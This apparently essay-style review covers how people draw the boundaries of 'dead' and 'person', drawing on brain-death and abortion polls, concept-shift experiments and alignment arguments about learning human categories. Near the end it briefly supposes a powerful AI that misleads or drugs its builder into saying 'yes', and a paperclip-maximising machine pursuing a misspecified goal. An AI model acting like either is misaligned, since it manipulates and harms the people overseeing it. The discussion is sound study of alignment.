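In the Ohio survey, respondents decided for themselves whether each patient was alive. *Abandoning the dead donor rule?* (Nair-Collins, Green and Sutin, 2015) reports an online survey of 1,096 Americans who were instead told that taking the organs would kill the donor. The donor in the scenario was a man in an irreversible coma after a car accident. He could not breathe unaided, was unaware of anything, felt no pain and had agreed to be a donor. About 71% of respondents thought this kind of donation should be legal.

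The researchers also asked people about donating their own organs. McGovern (2014) reported in *Doctors Push to Allow Death by Organ Donation* that 85% were willing to donate after death, and 76% of those would also donate in the man's situation. That is about 65% of the whole sample. McGovern nevertheless wrote that more than 75% of Americans support taking organs even if it kills the patient.

Veatch was too harsh in calling the survey "meaningless". He argued that the man met criteria that most countries recognise as brain death, so taking his organs would not break the dead donor rule. The survey does show that most respondents were not put off by being told that the operation would cause death. But some of them may have thought the man was already dead, despite the description. The 71% is therefore weak evidence that people would accept taking organs from someone they considered alive,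 and even weaker evidence about a vegetative patient who breathes unaided.

Support for the dead donor rule can also be misleading. DuBois (1999), in *Ethical assessments of brain death and organ procurement policies*, surveyed about 600 transplant doctors, coordinators, and medical and nursing students. Ninety-five percent supported the rule, but more than 60% also supported taking organs from two groups that the law counts as alive: patients who had lost only their higher brain functions, and babies with anencephaly, who are born without most of the brain.

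*A scoping review of the perceptions of death* (Skowronski, Ramnani and colleagues, 2021) helps explain this apparent contradiction. It reports that 62% of the respondents also agreed that higher-brain death is death. Someone who holds that view can take organs from a patient with higher-brain death and believe they are following the rule. If DuBois had asked only about the rule, he would have found near-unanimity and missed the disagreement about what "dead" means.

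### Doctors and nurses

Doctors and nurses also disagree about brain death, which suggests that a lack of medical knowledge isn't the only reason people disagree. Skowronski and colleagues reviewed 45 surveys from around the world, 32 of which covered brain death, mainly among healthcare workers. In most of them, about 75% of respondents accepted brain death as the death of the person. The results varied widely by place and profession. In one French survey, 8% of healthcare workers rejected brain death as true death, while in a survey in Qatar, 47% of doctors and 18% of nurses accepted it. Fewer than half of the respondents in Qatar knew that their country's law recognised brain death.

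In 1989, Stuart Youngner and colleagues published one of the earliest surveys, of 195 American doctors and nurses likely to deal with organ donors. Only 35% correctly identified the legal and medical criteria for death, and 58% did not apply any one concept of death consistently. More recently, *The Understanding of Human Death by Polish Early Career Pre-Specialist Physicians* reported that the vast majority of the young doctors surveyed understood death in a way that conflicted with Poland's binding definition.

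Neurologists often diagnose brain death, so their answers are especially informative. For *A survey of American neurologists about brain death*, Ari Joffe and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 500 neurologists and received 192 usable replies. Respondents could choose several reasons that could explain why brain death is death. Almost half (48%) chose a higher-brain reason, 27% chose the President's Commission's reason, the loss of integration, and 12% chose the President's Council's idea of vital work. When asked to explain in their own words, half gave no concept, either leaving the space blank or repeating that the brain had stopped working.

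Neurologists, too, gave different answers to different questions. More than half (54%) denied that brain death and cardiac death are "the same state". But when the researchers described a brain-dead patient whose family had kept her on a ventilator for eight months, only 16% denied that she had been dead throughout. The first question was badly worded because it asked both whether the two are the same state and, in brackets, whether both are death of the patient. A neurologist could believe that both states are death and still answer "no" because only the brain-dead patient has a heartbeat.

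The same survey described a pregnant woman whom doctors supported for 11 weeks after she met the criteria for brain death. Most respondents thought she was dead by the second examination, but 19% chose a later time or none of the listed times. Eleven neurologists chose the time after the baby's delivery. Delivery does not change the condition of the mother's brain, so they may have been thinking about when doctors could stop treating her.

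Seventy percent of the neurologists also differed from clinical practice in thinking that any electrical activity on an electroencephalogram rules out brain death. More than 20% of patients who meet the standard clinical criteria have some. The survey answers don't show whether these neurologists were unaware that the clinical tests can miss such activity, or knew this and thought that such patients should not count as dead.

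### Mistakes and differences in values

Developers can resolve disagreements that rest on factual mistakes by informing annotators, but disagreements that rest on values would remain even if everyone knew the facts. Skowronski and colleagues warn that many studies of brain death assume that people who doubt it lack knowledge, when some reject it because of their values.

Many people know little about brain death. *What Does the Public Need to Know About Brain Death?* (Busl, 2020) cites an analysis of news coverage that found misinformation about brain death in 72% of articles and an explanation of the term in fewer than 4%. Even among relatives of brain-dead patients, only 28% could define it correctly.

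For *When is a person dead?*, Sarti, Honarmand and colleagues (2023) described two men to a representative sample of 2,000 Canadians, asked whether each was dead, and asked what might change their minds. Doctors had found the first man brain-dead after a motorbike crash, and machines and drugs kept his heart beating. The second man's heart had stopped after his family chose to end life support, and a doctor declared him dead five minutes later. Both men met Canada's criteria for death. Of the respondents, 67.2% called the first man dead, 19.1% did not and 13.7% were unsure, while 81.2% called the second man dead. More than a third (37.5%) gave different answers about the two men.

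Most people who doubted that a man was dead said they needed more information about how doctors determine death. Many thought that brain scans or a third doctor's opinion would make them more likely to agree. People who answered "not dead" were also less confident than people who answered "dead". This suggests that many doubts came from missing facts or a lack of trust in the diagnosis. But people who followed a religion were more likely to have doubts about either man, and information may do less to change a religious objection.

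The wording may explain part of the difference between the two men. The second description ended with a doctor declaring that the patient "has died", while the first used only the phrase "brain dead" and twice mentioned that the man's heart was being kept beating. An earlier description can also influence answers to a later one. To reduce that problem, Tan, Cruse and colleagues (2026), in *Willing to Donate?*, presented three donation scenarios in random order to 505 people in the UK.

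Teaching people the facts and then asking their view is more direct than asking what would change their minds, which yields only a prediction. In *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, Nicholas Ludka and two colleagues showed 1,386 American adults a two-minute video about brain death. Participants averaged 88% on a five-question quiz afterwards. They then read about a brain-dead patient whose family insisted that the patient was alive until the heart stopped, and 81.1% correctly answered that the patient was dead under US law.

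The video may not explain the difference from Canada's 67.2%, because the Canadian researchers asked whether the man was dead, without mentioning the law. Ludka and colleagues also had no comparison group that skipped the video, so their survey cannot show how many people it persuaded.

Their other questions are more useful. If the family rejected brain death, 41.9% of participants would require the hospital to continue treatment. Among those who knew that the patient was legally dead, 34.1% still would. Some of them may not have considered the patient dead despite knowing the law, while others may have thought the patient was dead but wanted to respect the family's wishes. Of all participants, 24.4% would want continued treatment for themselves, which is harder to explain as respect for someone else's wishes.

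Attitudes also differed between religious groups, even after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores. This is evidence that people disagreed about values, although some groups were very small, with only 36 Muslims and 18 Jews. Some mistakes also remained. After the video, 12.5% still thought a brain-dead person could wake up, and almost a third of those who wanted treatment to continue did not choose any treatment that would keep the heart beating, such as a ventilator. A longer lesson might have changed more answers, but the survey cannot show how many.

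A study of 169 Polish medical students is a clearer example of people agreeing on a fact but disagreeing about death. *The impact of clinical education on knowledge and attitudes towards brain death* reports that 98% of the students agreed that brain death is irreversible, but only 43% agreed that it is equivalent to cardiopulmonary death. Another 38% disagreed, and the rest had no opinion. Students in the clinical years accepted the equivalence more often than those in earlier years, but the difference was small and could be due to chance. The students may still have disagreed about other facts, such as how long a brain-dead body can survive.

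Some differences between answers cannot come from differences in knowledge, because the same person gives both answers. In *Minds, brains, and hearts*, Neiders and Dranseika (2020) let people choose between whole-brain, higher-brain and heart-and-lung criteria for death. Participants tended to accept less restrictive criteria for their own deaths than for those of their closest relatives. If annotators do the same, they will draw the boundary in different places when asked "Would you be dead?" and "Would your mother be dead?"

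A patient's wishes can also affect whether people consider the patient dead. In a Canadian survey that Skowronski and colleagues reviewed, 68% of respondents thought a patient was dead after five minutes without circulation if there was an order not to resuscitate, compared with 53% if there was no such order. The researchers recruited only 189 people, at a public festival, so the exact figures mean little. But the direction of the difference is what one would expect if people care whether anyone is going to restart the heart, as the drafters who preferred "permanent" to "irreversible" did.

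### When an embryo or fetus becomes a person

The results of polls about embryos depend even more on wording. The table shows results from four American polls, reported by PJ Media's *47 Percent of Americans Think Life Begins at Conception* (2018), Aleteia (2022), The 19th (2024), and Hartig, Cerda and Kallo's *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (2026).

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
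|---|---|---|
| Marist, 2018 | when life begins | conception 47%, viability 14%, birth 10% (other answers not shown) |
| YouGov, 2022 | when a fetus becomes a person | conception 31%, heartbeat 24%, brain 10%, viability 21%, birth 14% |
| The 19th and SurveyMonkey, 2024 | whether a fetus should have a person's legal rights | 53% against; 41% want the government to protect its rights from conception |
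| Pew Research Center, 2026 | whether "human life begins at conception, so an embryo is a person with rights" fits the respondent's view | extremely or very well 39%, somewhat well 17%, not well 43% |

In Marist's poll, 47% of people chose conception as the start of life, while 31% in YouGov's poll chose it as the point when someone becomes a person. Many people may think that a human life begins at conception and becomes a person later, but the gap may also reflect differences between the polls, which were four years apart and offered different answers. YouGov's respondents could choose the heartbeat, and some of the 24% who did might have chosen conception from Marist's list. Anti-abortion groups were involved in both polls. The Knights of Columbus released the first with Marist, and Americans United for Life commissioned the second.

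Pew's statement has a different problem, because it joins a claim about when life begins to a conclusion about rights, and someone who accepts the claim but rejects the conclusion has no good way to answer. Changing "embryo" to "fetus" made little difference, however. In Pew Research Center's *Broad Public Support for Legal Abortion Persists 2 Years After Dobbs* (2024), 35% of respondents strongly identified with the statement that an embryo is a person with rights, and 37% did so when the statement was about a fetus. Most respondents apparently did not make the careful distinction that lawyers and biologists make between the two.

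Questions about rights can produce much larger majorities. In the YouGov poll, 89% supported protecting "unborn children" from violence and 80% supported their right "to be born", according to Crosswalk. Yet 35% of the same sample thought a fetus becomes a person only at viability or birth. The phrase "unborn children" encourages sympathetic answers and doesn't specify the stage of pregnancy, so respondents may have pictured a fetus near birth. People can also want to protect a fetus without thinking it is a person, as California's legislators did when they changed the murder statute.

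Calling an embryo a person also doesn't determine someone's views on abortion. In 2024, 32% of Pew's respondents said that their views fit, at least somewhat, both the statement about the embryo's rights and a statement that the decision to have an abortion should belong solely to the pregnant woman. Some may agree with Judith Jarvis Thomson that a fetus can be a person and still have no right to use a woman's body. Others may find both statements partly convincing. A developer who inferred these respondents' views on abortion from the label "person" would get many of them wrong.

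The choice of annotators would matter as much as the wording. In the same survey, 53% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats, including independents who lean towards each party, strongly identified with the statement about embryos. Men and women hardly differed on it in 2026. A developer could balance a panel by sex and still get very different labels depending on its members' party leanings.

### Whether opinion has moved

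Pollsters have tracked opinion on abortion law for much longer than opinion on personhood. Pew Research Center's *America's Abortion Quandary* reported that 56% of Americans in 2022 agreed at least somewhat with Pew's personhood statement, which then referred to a fetus. Later versions referred to an embryo, and the share who agreed was 54% in 2024 and 56% in 2026. Strong agreement rose from 35% to 39% between those two surveys, which is more than sampling error would easily explain, but two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

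In both 1995 and 2026, 60% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases, but the parties have moved apart. Between 2007 and 2026, support rose from 63% to 84% among Democrats and fell from 39% to 36% among Republicans, so the gap doubled from 24 to 48 points. Developers who checked only the national figures for 1995 and 2026 would miss this divergence.

Even the long comparison is imperfect, because the older figures come from telephone polls, some by other organisations, and the figures since 2019 come from an online panel, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion on Abortion*. Averages for each party also cannot show whether people changed their minds about abortion or changed parties because of it. To find out whether a person's own boundary moves, researchers have to question the same person repeatedly, or change the cases she sees and see how her answers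 change.

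## Experiments on how people's category boundaries move

An annotator's answer about a borderline case can depend on which cases she saw just before it. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with Harvard students. When clear examples of a category became rare, the students began to include borderline cases that they had earlier left out.

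### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first experiment, each participant judged 1,000 coloured dots, shown one at a time for half a second each. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and the participant pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed the same for one group, but for the other it fell in steps to 40%, 28% and 16% over the next 150 dots, then stayed at 6%.

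The researchers compared participants' answers for the first 200 dots with those for the last 200. Participants who saw a steady mix classified the dots the same way both times. Participants who saw blue dots become rare called more of the in-between dots blue at the end than at the start. Six more experiments varied the design.

| Experiment | Judgment | Participants analysed | What the researchers changed | Effect on the category |
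|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this dot blue? | 21 | blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | widened |
| 2 | Is this dot blue? | 39 | the same, with a warning | widened |
| 3 | Is this dot blue? | 91 | the same, with requests and bonuses for consistency | widened |
| 4 | Is this dot blue? | 37 | blue dots fell gradually or all at once | widened |
| 5 | Is this dot blue? | 22 | blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | narrowed |
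| 6 | Is this person a threat? | 48 | threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | widened |
| 7 | Should this research go ahead? | 84 | unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | widened |

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants in advance that blue dots would become less common. In the third, they asked some participants to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again, and gave others the same instruction plus an offer of $10 bonuses for the five most consistent people in the experiment. The boundary still moved in both experiments. Compared with giving no instruction, offering the bonus made the effect about 30% smaller by the researchers' statistical measure, but the effect was larger when participants got the instruction alone. A small chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive, so a larger payment might have reduced the effect more. The researchers tried warnings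 and payments only with dots, so these results don't show whether people could keep a moral boundary from moving if they tried.

Only the seventh experiment concerned a moral category. Participants played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for research on volunteers. About 360 Americans had already rated the proposals online, and the researchers used those ratings to class each proposal as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, scientists would give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching and record their reaction when it caused itching instead. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

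However, for the ambiguous proposals, the researchers chose those with middling average ratings on which raters agreed most. The experiment is therefore better evidence about mildly doubtful cases than about cases that sharply divide people, such as the moral status of an embryo.

### How far the boundary moves, and why

Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, repeated Levari and colleagues' dot and proposal tasks with 60 younger and 60 older adults. One dot was a third of the way from purple to blue. Among younger adults who saw blue dots become rare, the share who called it blue rose from 19% at the start to 73% at the end. Among older adults, whose average age was 70, the share rose from 30% to 58%.

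The moral shift was smaller. The share of younger adults who would forbid the research in one borderline proposal rose from 33% to 50%. Older adults showed no statistically significant shift on the proposals. These percentages describe single items, and the researchers call them anecdotal, but the same age difference appeared in each task as a whole.

To explain the difference, they used a model by the psychologist Robert Wilson. It predicts the probability p that someone will answer "blue" or "unethical":

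p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β_f f + β_F F + β_C C

Here f is the current item, F sums up the items the person has recently seen, and C sums up her own recent answers. Each β is a weight, and β₀ is her general leaning. The curve has the same form as in the made-up ventilator example, except that it now depends on what came before. Recent items make the current one look less like them, so after a run of purple dots the next dot looks bluer. Recent answers have the opposite effect, since someone who has just said "not blue" many times tends to say it again. In the dot task, older adults repeated their earlier answers more, which would have held their boundary in place, so this kind of stability may not reflect a firmer grasp of the category.

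*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes another explanation, range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item partly by its rank among the items they have recently seen. At the start of the experiment, a dot a third of the way toward the blue end of the range is bluer than about 33% of the dots. Once only 6% of dots come from the blue end, the same dot is bluer than about 63% of them. Levari (2022) tested this explanation by adding more extreme examples of the category as it became rare, so that borderline items kept their relative position, and found that the shift shrank or disappeared.

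The effect may also depend on timing. Wilson noticed that it was smallest for the research proposals, which participants saw about five seconds apart, while they saw the dots less than a second apart. Doctors and judges often decide borderline cases days or months apart. If the effect fades as the gap grows, it could be a bigger problem for annotators, who label one case after another, than for a court.

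### Weaker and missing effects

Other researchers replicated the colour result in two experiments, reported in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. The paper also reports that the mix of colours changed how similar the colours looked to people who were not sorting them into categories. That suggests the shift is not just a change in how people use the word "blue".

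Results for social categories are less consistent. Devine and colleagues had 419 young women judge computer-generated bodies as "overweight" or "not overweight". For one group, thin bodies rose from 50% to 94% of the images, and these women became more likely to call in-between bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, reran the study with 201 women in 2024 and found a shift in the same direction, but it was too small to rule out chance.

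The failure is weak evidence against the effect because the design had a flaw. The original researchers had expected women to be unsure about bodies with a body mass index near 20, but judgments shifted most for bodies between roughly 23 and 32. The design classed those bodies as overweight, so participants saw few of them once thin bodies made up 94% of the images. The flaw also makes the original result less secure than its large sample suggests. In a later experiment with young men, which Albrecht and Spektor cite, changing the share of muscular bodies moved the boundary, but changing the share of thin ones did not.

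*‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) applied the research-proposal design to mental illness, which, like death, has both a medical definition and an everyday meaning. The researchers asked 138 students in Germany whether each of 240 short descriptions was part of a mental illness. As descriptions of severe symptoms became rare, students more often counted milder ones as part of one, such as having few social contacts and tending to withdraw. The effect was small, and the researchers estimated that their experiment had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

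Feedback can reverse the shift. Airport screeners and radiologists look for very rare things and tend to become too reluctant to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rare can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30–40%. In classification tasks, people who are told after each answer whether they were right usually narrow the rare category, while people who get no feedback widen it.

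In more complex tasks, withholding feedback may only prevent a category from narrowing, not widen it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to spot abnormal blood cells, whose share of the images fell from 50% to 20%. Both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when they received feedback, but neither group's boundary moved significantly without it. The widening without feedback was also weak in *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions.

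Lyu and colleagues conclude that the widening is weaker and less consistent than the narrowing, but they think it is robust when people get no feedback, don't know how common the category is and have no clear standard to judge by. Annotators who label disputed moral cases are often in that position, because nobody can tell them the right answer. But the direct evidence for a moral category comes from one task with one set of proposals, and the effect did not clearly appear in older adults.

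### A learning model that moved the other way

Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a learning model would show the same shift as people. They used a long short-term memory network, a standard model that processes items in order and retains some information about earlier ones. Each item was a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label changed from one category to the other around 0.5. The first 500 training items were spread evenly across this range, but 90% of the next 500 came from its lower half.

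On a balanced test, the network classified both categories well. When the upper category was rare, the network recognised every member of the common category but assigned 39% of the rare category's members to the common one, whereas people in the dot experiments had expanded the rare category. Training rewards a model for making few mistakes overall, and assigning an ambiguous item to the common category is usually correct.

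This result may not reveal a basic difference between people and machines. The network learned from correct labels, which are a form of feedback, and people who get feedback also tend to favour the common category. The network was also tiny, and the researchers accept that more complex models might behave differently. But the practical problem remains, because models learn from labels, while the annotators who supply those labels often get no feedback.

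Suppose a funder uses a model to screen research proposals. At first, a third of them are clearly unethical, and annotators reject one borderline proposal 33% of the time. The model learns to predict that figure. Scientists then stop submitting the worst proposals, and annotators start rejecting the borderline one 50% of the time, as the younger adults did in the experiment by Devine and colleagues. If developers leave the model unchanged, it now disagrees with its annotators. If they retrain it on the new mix of proposals but keep the old standard for labels, it might become more lenient and the gap could grow. If they retrain it on the new labels, it will agree with the annotators again, but the boundary will have moved without anyone deciding to move it.

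Developers could detect the change by including old cases in each new batch and checking whether annotators still give the same answers. They could also keep the share of clear cases constant, since participants who saw a steady mix did not shift their judgments.

The same shift could happen with "dead". An annotator who has just labelled hundreds of patients who are plainly alive might be readier to call a vegetative patient dead than one who has just labelled many corpses. This prediction is based on the experiments with dots and proposals, and it may fail if the annotator applies a definite criterion, such as the legal one.

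### Repetition and wording

Reading about the same wrongdoing many times can make it seem less wrong. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, sent 607 American adults five headlines a day by text message for 15 days. Some described invented corporate misdeeds, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby. On the sixteenth day, participants rated eight of these headlines and eight new ones from 0 to 100 for how unethical the behaviour was. The average rating was 79.40 for repeated headlines and 80.85 for new ones.

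Earlier laboratory experiments had found a difference about twice as large. Each repetition had less effect than the one before. The researchers estimate that going from one viewing to sixteen lowers the rating by about 2 points. Participants felt less angry about misdeeds they had already read about, which seemed to explain much of the effect. A shift this small could change a yes-or-no label on a case close to an annotator's cut-off, though it would not make anyone approve of slapping a baby.

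Changes in wording can have much larger effects. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the first option as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When they described it as letting 400 die, only 22% chose it. The participants were choosing between policies rather than judging a category, but the results show how much answers can change when the facts stay the same.

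The philosopher Joshua Knobe argues that such results need not mean that people's judgments are unstable. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe, 2025), he contrasts them with claims that a dirty desk or a hot cup of coffee can transform someone's moral judgments. Those claims have failed to replicate. On his view, people can have stable intuitions that contradict one another. For example, someone can consistently prefer the safe option under one description, prefer the gamble under the other, and believe that the description shouldn't matter.

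If Knobe is right, annotators could give the same answers every month and still have no single boundary for a model to learn. Developers would have to vary the wording of the question to discover that people's answers conflict, and then decide which answer to use. Language models can also be sensitive to wording, so a model might not reproduce even the answers that people give consistently.

### Less mind than the dead

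Kurt Gray, Annie Knickman and Daniel Wegner tested how people think about the minds of vegetative patients in *More Dead Than Dead* (2011). They told 201 people about a man named David who had been in a car accident and, depending on the version, recovered, died or was left in a persistent vegetative state. Participants rated his mental capacities, such as whether he had feelings, could remember his life and knew right from wrong, on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, they attributed less of a mind to him when he was vegetative (−1.73) than when he had died (−0.29) or recovered (1.77).

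Beliefs about an afterlife seem to explain part of this. In a second experiment, the researchers described the dead man's body lying in a coffin. Less religious participants rated his mind about as low as the vegetative patient's, while more religious participants still rated it higher. In a third experiment, people judged an early death to be better than a vegetative state.

These participants did not say whether the vegetative patient was dead, so their ratings don't show that they would have called him dead. In the Ohio survey, only about a third of respondents called such a patient dead. But the results make it hard to place patients on a single scale from alive to dead. A vegetative patient has less brain function than a healthy person and more than a corpse, yet people can attribute less mind to him than to a corpse. A model that treated "has no mind" as evidence of "dead" could therefore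 wrongly infer that people who consider him mindless also consider him dead.

### Mistakes and changes of mind

Levari and colleagues take no position on whether it is good that concepts such as "trauma" and "aggression" have widened in recent decades. They point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen.

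In the dot experiment with bonuses, the researchers asked participants to be consistent, so anyone whose boundary moved had failed at the task. They did not ask this of participants who served on the imaginary ethics board. A participant who began rejecting the itching plant proposal may have lost track of her standard, or, with fewer outrageous proposals to compare it with, she may have noticed that deceiving volunteers in this way is wrong. As in the kidney study, her answers alone would not show which had happened.

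The experiments were also short. Participants judged the dots, faces and proposals in a single session, and Albrecht and Spektor say it is unclear whether the shift lasts after the mix of cases returns to normal. Pillai and colleagues followed people for 16 days. None of these researchers tracked how the same people used "dead" or "person" over years, and polls that span decades usually sample different people each time. The acceptance of brain death was also a different kind of change from the shifts in these experiments, since committees published their reasons and legislatures voted on the result.

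Researchers could separate mistakes from changes of mind by showing participants their early and late answers to the same case and asking which one they stand by. Participants who chose the early answer would be admitting that the late one was a mistake. If they chose the late answer and could explain why, that would be better evidence that they had changed their minds, though they might be inventing the reason afterwards.

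## Arguments over whether there is a boundary to learn

Experiments can show that someone's boundary has moved, but not whether there is a right place for it. If there is no right place, or if it depends on values that nobody has worked out, more careful labelling will not reveal it. Philosophers have long argued over whether moral and legal terms have right boundaries. One version of the argument aimed at AI starts from the word "poison".

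### Poison, death and paperclips

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky proposed the term "unnatural category" for a category whose boundary depends sensitively on what its users value. Nobody could tell that hemlock and cyanide are poisons and carrots are not by examining the substances alone, because the classification depends on their effect on a human body. Roughly, a fatal poison is one that leaves the person who takes it dead. An ordinary experiment seems able to test for that, provided everyone can tell who is dead.

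Yudkowsky then imagined two poisons. One destroys a kidney, which is dangerous but not fatal because people can live with one kidney. The other destroys nearly all the neurons in the brain but leaves enough of the brain stem for the body to keep breathing in a hospital. He expected readers to call the second poison fatal. He argued that we classify the two differently, even though both destroy an organ, because we care much more about the brain than about a kidney.

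Many people would not call the brain poison fatal. It leaves its victim in something like a vegetative state, and only about a third of respondents in the Ohio survey called a vegetative patient dead. But their disagreement supports his main point, that people can accept the same brain scan and still disagree about whether the patient is dead. He thought no test would settle the question until they agreed on which facts were morally relevant.

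To show why this matters for AI, he described a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Its builder trains it on examples of paperclips and near misses such as staples. It classifies further examples correctly, so the builder puts it to work. Once it becomes powerful, it starts to fill the universe with paperclips the size of molecules. The builder had never thought of these. If he had, he would have hesitated and then decided they weren't real paperclips, but nothing in the training examples ruled them out.

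Any set of examples leaves some new cases open, even for "bird". According to Yudkowsky, most people want paperclips for a purpose, so they can test an odd object by trying to hold papers together with it. But someone who values paperclips for their own sake has no such test, and an AI system can't run an experiment to find out what he would have decided.

The machine could ask its builder, but Yudkowsky hinted that the words "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'" have boundaries too. A machine might phrase its question misleadingly, or drug the builder until he agreed, and still satisfy its own learned idea of asking. This problem is serious for a powerful machine that benefits from hearing "yes", but much smaller for a hospital system that gains nothing from either answer and can refer doubtful cases to a doctor.

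### Terri Schiavo

Yudkowsky's real example was Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman whose heart stopped in February 1990, when she was 26. Lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain, and doctors diagnosed a persistent vegetative state. She breathed without a machine but received food and water through a tube.

In 1998 her husband, Michael, asked a court to allow the tube's removal. Her parents opposed him. In 2000 Judge George Greer found clear and convincing evidence that she would not have wanted to be kept alive in this condition, based on remarks that her husband and two of his relatives remembered her making. Her parents disputed those remarks and later the diagnosis. After hearing from five doctors in 2002, Greer again found that she was in a vegetative state.

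Doctors removed the tube three times. They replaced it after two days in 2001 because of further litigation, and again in 2003 because Florida's legislature had passed a law that let the governor order them to. The state's supreme court struck down that law, and doctors removed the tube a third time on 18 March 2005. Congress then passed a law that let her parents take the case to federal court, but the judges declined to order the tube's return, and she died on 31 March. The autopsy found that her brain weighed about half as much as expected and that the damage had been irreversible.

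The courts treated her as a living patient with a right to refuse treatment and tried to establish what she would have chosen. They never redefined death or asked whether she was still a person. A model trained on the case would learn that she was alive and that doctors could lawfully stop feeding her. Yudkowsky used her case to show how hard it is to say whether ending life support is murder, but the judges decided it without drawing the boundary he had in mind.

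Their approach worked only because the law already allowed living patients to refuse a feeding tube, and it would not help with a patient whose wishes nobody knew. It also left the family free to draw the line between life and death in a different place. On her gravestone, her husband gave February 1990 as the date she "departed this Earth" and March 2005 as the date she was "at peace".

### The case that the world supplies the boundaries

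John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has put forward the best-known argument that machines will learn human concepts without much help. He calls it the natural abstraction hypothesis. To predict what a gearbox will do, an engineer needs to know the angle of each gear but not the positions of its atoms, because the effects of individual atoms cancel out before they reach the next gear. Wentworth thinks that most of the world is like this. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides his hypothesis into three claims:

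- For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters to things far away.
- People's everyday concepts, such as "tree", are those summaries.
- Many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries.

A toddler can learn "apple" from one or two examples. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth estimates that there are about 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to divide all possible one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples. A learner who treated them all as equally likely would need around 2^1,000,000 examples. Children must therefore start with strong expectations about which groupings deserve a word. Wentworth explains these expectations by arguing that the world itself makes some groupings far more useful than others.

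Wentworth does not claim that these concepts have sharp edges. A whale shares many features with fish and many with other mammals, so it lies at the edge of both groups. Biologists classify it as a mammal because ancestry and metabolism matter for most of their questions, but someone studying body shape would learn more by comparing it with fish. Wentworth also suggests that when people who use a word keep confusing one another, it is a sign that the word has no natural abstraction behind it.

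In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth extended the idea to values. A system trained to predict the world has to predict people, and people act on their values, so the system may represent those values in some simple form. He put the chance of this at about 70% for a broad class of systems. Developers would then train the system on labels that reflect human values imperfectly. He hoped the system would use the model of human values it already had, because this would be easier than learning the labellers' quirks. For that to happen, the labels must be good enough to point to the right concept but too noisy for the system to learn exactly how the labellers produced them. Wentworth was not sure any labels could meet both conditions, and he gave the whole plan about a 10% chance of working in the short term.

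Language models offer a more direct route, since they learn from text in which people use moral words, argue over them and apply them to new cases. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that the meaning of a word such as "fairness" consists of its connections to everything people associate with it. If so, a model trained on enough text has already learned what fairness means, including the contradictions, before anyone trains it to behave well. They accept that such a model will misrepresent cultures that have left little written text.

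In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued on more practical grounds that human values are easier to specify than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested. He cited as evidence that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person. Barnett agreed that GPT-4 had not solved a separate problem they had long stressed, that a machine can understand what people value without caring about it.

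A machine also may not need to get every case right. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, responds to a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems will have dangerously alien motives. Carlsmith concedes that a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous if a very powerful system pursued it as hard as possible, as the paperclip machine does. But he wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, and he thinks such systems can tolerate more mistakes. An image classifier can be useful even if it disagrees with people about some pictures of cats, and people disagree about some of those pictures too.

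These arguments make it likely that a model can learn what "dead" and "person" usually mean. Before ventilators, "dead" was close to an ideal natural abstraction, because one sign of death reliably predicted the others. A brain-dead patient is now at the edge of two groups, like the whale. Wentworth's theory does not require a line between the groups, but surgeons need one because they must either remove a donor's whole heart or leave it in place.

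Carlsmith's tolerance for error helps less with disputed moral boundaries than with cats. A classifier can get rare and unimportant pictures wrong without doing much harm, but hospitals see brain-dead patients regularly, and a mistake about one could kill someone. The argument of Pock and colleagues also proves less than their title suggests. If a model has learned every side of the dispute about embryos, it has learned several boundaries, and someone still has to choose which one it should apply.

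### Concepts that depend on the user's own mind

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's best guess was that his disagreement with Yudkowsky stems from Yudkowsky rejecting natural abstractions and expecting advanced AI to think in concepts that people could not translate into their own. If so, he wrote, an AI with the goal of keeping "humans" around might replace us with something that needed fewer resources and fitted its own concept of a human. He gave Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right.

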